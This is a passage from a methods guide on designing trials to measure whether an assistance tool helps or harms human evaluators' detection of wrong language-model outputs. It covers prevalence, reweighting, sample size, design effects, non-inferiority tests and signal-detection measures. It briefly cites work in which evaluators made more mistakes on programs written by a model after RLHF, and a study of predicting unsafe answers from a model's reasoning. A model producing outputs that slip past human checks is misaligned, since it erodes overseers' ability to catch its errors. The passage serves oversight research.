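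So a test set in which half the items are wrong probably overstates how many errors evaluators will catch at work. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example moved to a job where errors were much rarer, and her criterion rose by 0.5 while her sensitivity stayed the same. Her detection rate would fall from 60% to about 40% without the tool, and from 30% to about 15% with it. The tool would still do harm, but it would lower her detection rate by about 25 points instead of 30.

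Some organisations might respond by continuing to plant known errors in live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that known targets with feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target that appeared in the planted trials. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study of seven remedies in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Planted errors would at least give an organisation a running estimate of the detection rate for the kinds of error it plants.

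### Reweighting to the error rate at work

If evaluators accept wrong outputs at the same rate in the trial as at work, and likewise for correct outputs, an experimenter can include many wrong outputs in the trial and then reweight the results to match the mix at work. Let $s$ be the share of wrong outputs in the trial and $q$ the share at work. Each judgment of a wrong output gets the weight $q/s$, and each judgment of a correct output gets $(1-q)/(1-s)$. If half the outputs in the trial are wrong and the model errs 2% of the time at work, the weights are 0.04 and 1.96.

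For the evaluator in the worked example, a job with 10,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong, would give these results.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 200 wrong outputs | 80 | 140 |
| False alarms among 9,800 correct outputs | 2,450 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 88.8% |

Reweighting raises the tool's accuracy gain from 6 points to 14, but the tool still lets through 60 more errors. Reporting the counts next to the reweighted accuracy lets readers see those errors.

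Reweighting is invalid if evaluators behave differently when errors are rare, as the visual search results suggest. None of those experiments involved checking a language model's answers, so the size of the shift in that task is unknown. An experimenter can measure it by running part of the trial with a lower share of errors, perhaps 10% instead of 50%, and comparing the conditional rates. If the rates differ, estimating sensitivity ($d'$) in the part with more errors and the criterion under realistic conditions is safer than reweighting the rates, because sensitivity seems to depend less than the criterion on how common errors are.

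The mix of error types in the trial also has to match the mix evaluators face at work. Suppose evaluators catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. A trial with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 60%, but if 80% of the errors at work are subtle, the rate there will be 42%. An experimenter who knows the mix at work can weight the detection rate for each type by its share of errors there, but weighting can't correct for a type of error that the trial left out.

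### How many judgments a trial needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50%. Two conventions set the size of the trial, a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the change if it is real. The number of wrong outputs that evaluators must judge in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

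The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Correct outputs don't count towards the 384, so the total depends on how common errors are. The hours in this table assume two minutes per judgment.

| Share of wrong outputs in the trial | Judgments per arm | Evaluator hours per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 768 | 26 |
| 20% | 1,920 | 64 |
| 5% | 7,680 | 256 |
| 1% | 38,400 | 1,280 |

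Test sets in which half the answers are wrong are popular partly because they require fewer judgments in total. A trial with roughly 100 wrong-answer judgments per group, the number Palod and colleagues collected, would have about a 30% chance of detecting this 10-point fall.

The table also assumes that every judgment is independent. In practice one evaluator accepts almost everything while another is strict, so 20 verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict each from 20 people. Some errors are also easy for everyone and others hard for everyone. The design effect is the factor by which the number of judgments has to grow to make up for this:

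$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho_e + (k - 1)\rho_o$$

Here $m$ is the number of wrong outputs each evaluator judges, and $k$ is the number of evaluators who judge each wrong output. Of the variation in verdicts, $\rho_e$ is the share that comes from differences between evaluators, and $\rho_o$ is the share that comes from differences between outputs.

Suppose each evaluator in a trial judges 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and no two evaluators see the same output. If $\rho_e$ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and each arm needs about 750 judgments of wrong outputs, which means 38 people making 3,800 judgments in all. If $\rho_e$ is 0.2, each arm needs 93 people. A pilot can give a rough estimate of $\rho_e$ before the experimenter commits to a budget.

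Reusing the same few errors is worse. If all 38 people judged the same 20 wrong outputs and $\rho_o$ were 0.1, the design effect would be 5.65. Recruiting more people can't fully solve this. If each arm had its own 20 errors, the trial would have only about a 52% chance of detecting the fall even with unlimited evaluators, because one arm might have got harder errors.

Showing the same errors in both arms removes most of that problem, since a hard error lowers detection in both, but the tool can still help more with some errors than others. In Palod and colleagues' study, each participant judged four wrong answers, two of which were the same for everyone. Each of those two therefore supplied about a quarter of a group's wrong-answer judgments, so one unusually persuasive explanation could have shifted the whole group's result.

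Alternatively, every evaluator can judge some outputs with the tool and others without it. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs fewer people. However, habits may carry over between conditions. For example, an evaluator who has worked with reassuring readouts may stay lenient after they are removed. Randomising which condition comes first lets researchers check for this.

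### Testing for a fall in detection

A mixed-effects model handles the repeated judgments in the analysis. It estimates the tool's average effect while allowing for strict and lenient evaluators and for easy and hard outputs. One version predicts the probability that evaluator $i$ rejects output $j$:

$$\Pr(\text{reject}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 TW + u_i + v_j)$$

$T$ is 1 if the evaluator has the tool and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is 1 if the output is wrong. $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$ and converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. $u_i$ represents how strict the evaluator is, and $v_j$ represents how suspicious the output looks to everyone. The experimenter should also let the tool's effect vary between evaluators and outputs, or the margins of error will usually be too narrow.

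This form gives the signal detection measures directly. In the worked example, $\beta_2$ is the unaided $d'$ of 0.93, and $\beta_3$ is the change in $d'$ with the tool, −0.17. The tool's effect on correct outputs, $\beta_1$, is −0.61, and its effect on wrong outputs, $\beta_1 + \beta_3$, is −0.78. Both are negative because the evaluator rejects fewer correct and wrong outputs when she uses the tool. All 2,000 verdicts come from her, so they can't show how the tool affects evaluators in general.

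A trial that finds no significant fall in error detection is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Suppose evaluators catch 60% of errors without the tool and 58% with it, based on 385 judgments of wrong outputs in each arm. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so the tool could be doing real harm.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the tool does not reduce detection by more than a set margin. The experimenter chooses this margin before the trial, as the largest fall in detection that the organisation would accept. The tool passes only if the confidence interval for the change in detection rules out a fall that large. With a margin of 5 points, the tool in the last paragraph fails. Passing takes a much larger trial. If the tool makes no difference to a 60% detection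 rate, each arm needs about 1,500 judgments of wrong outputs for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, or about 380 with a 10-point margin, before any allowance for clustering.

The margin should depend on how much harm a missed error does. If an organisation checks 10,000 outputs a year and 2% of them are wrong, a fall in detection of 5 percentage points would let through ten more errors a year. Its managers can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing statistics. They should set the margin before anyone sees the data, because a team that has already bought the tool will be tempted to choose a margin that lets the tool pass.

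Designing a trial to detect harm is worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect.

Testing accuracy alone could miss a fall in detection. If a fifth of the outputs are wrong, a 10-point fall in detection lowers accuracy by only 2 points, and a 2.5-point fall in the false-alarm rate cancels that. Even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, showing a fall in accuracy from 72% to 70% would take about 8,070 judgments per arm, compared with 1,920 for the fall in detection.

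In the worked example, the 6-point rise in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. A trial ten times as large would cut that margin to about 1 point, but it would still give the team no information about the 60 extra misses.

### Evaluation time

A tool can also slow evaluators down or speed them up, which changes how many outputs they can check. Studies that report only accuracy leave this out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

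If the evaluator in the worked example takes two minutes per output without the tool and one and a half with it, the tool saves about eight hours per thousand outputs. In that time, a colleague without the tool could re-check 250 of the 860 outputs that the evaluator accepted. A random 250 would include about 41 of her 140 misses, and a colleague who catches 60% of errors would find about 24 of them. Together they would catch 84 errors, compared with the 120 that the evaluator caught without the tool in the same total time. Even a colleague who caught every error would bring the total to only 101.

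Time spent is also a poor substitute for measuring detection. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF and still made more mistakes.

Learning to use a tool also takes time, and training doesn't always help. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking*, asked seven graduate students to read a model's reasoning and predict whether its final answer would be safe. The students who first saw 100 labelled examples did worse than the others. Interviews suggested they had picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning, and one student estimated that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. A linear probe trained on the same 100 examples outperformed all the students.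 A tool's benefit may therefore depend on whether its users can learn to read it in the time they have.

### Reading the results

The next table lists the changes each kind of effect usually produces compared with having no tool, assuming the model is right more than half the time.

| Measure | Better judgment | Rational deference | Harmful deference | Excess suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up | Up or steady | Up or down | Usually down |
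| Detection rate | Up or steady | Down | Down | Up |
| $d'$ | Up | Steady | Steady or down | Steady or down |
| Criterion $c$ | Near the best cut-off | Up, towards the best cut-off | Up, past the best cut-off | Down, past the best cut-off |
| Confidence on misses | Well below that on correct acceptances | Still below that on correct acceptances | As high as on correct acceptances | Low, with few misses |
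| Discrimination loss | Down | Steady or down | Up, or zero if she accepts everything | Up, or zero if she rejects everything |

Accuracy, detection and $d'$ can look the same in the two deference columns. Telling the columns apart requires knowing the best cut-off, which depends on how serious a miss is, so an organisation has to specify this before it can interpret its trial. When misses are serious, a sensible policy can lower accuracy, because catching more errors means accepting more false alarms.

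The worked example gives these values.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 78% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| $d'$ | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Confidence on misses (on correct acceptances) | 71% (76%) | 89% (88%) |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.33 |

Detection fell by half and the fall in $d'$ could be chance, which rules out better judgment and excess suspicion. That leaves the two kinds of deference, and which one it is depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The tool increases the total harm from her errors if a miss is more than twice as bad. This is true of almost any oversight job, so her deference would be harmful there.

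The last two rows are bad results even if misses do little damage. An evaluator who responded rationally to a reliable model would have kept the rejections with the strongest evidence and been less confident in her misses than in her correct acceptances.

Some results don't fit a single column. In the invented trial with placebo and real readouts, the real readouts improved evaluators' sensitivity but also made them more lenient, and detection fell by 5 points. Per thousand outputs, evaluators with real readouts had ten more misses and 80 fewer false alarms, so the tool is a net benefit unless a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm.

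That tool would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, although it improves evaluators' judgment. Adopting it unchanged would let more errors through, but evaluators would lose the better evidence if it were dropped. The experimenter could instead ask evaluators to reject more readily when they use the tool, then rerun the trial to see whether detection recovers.
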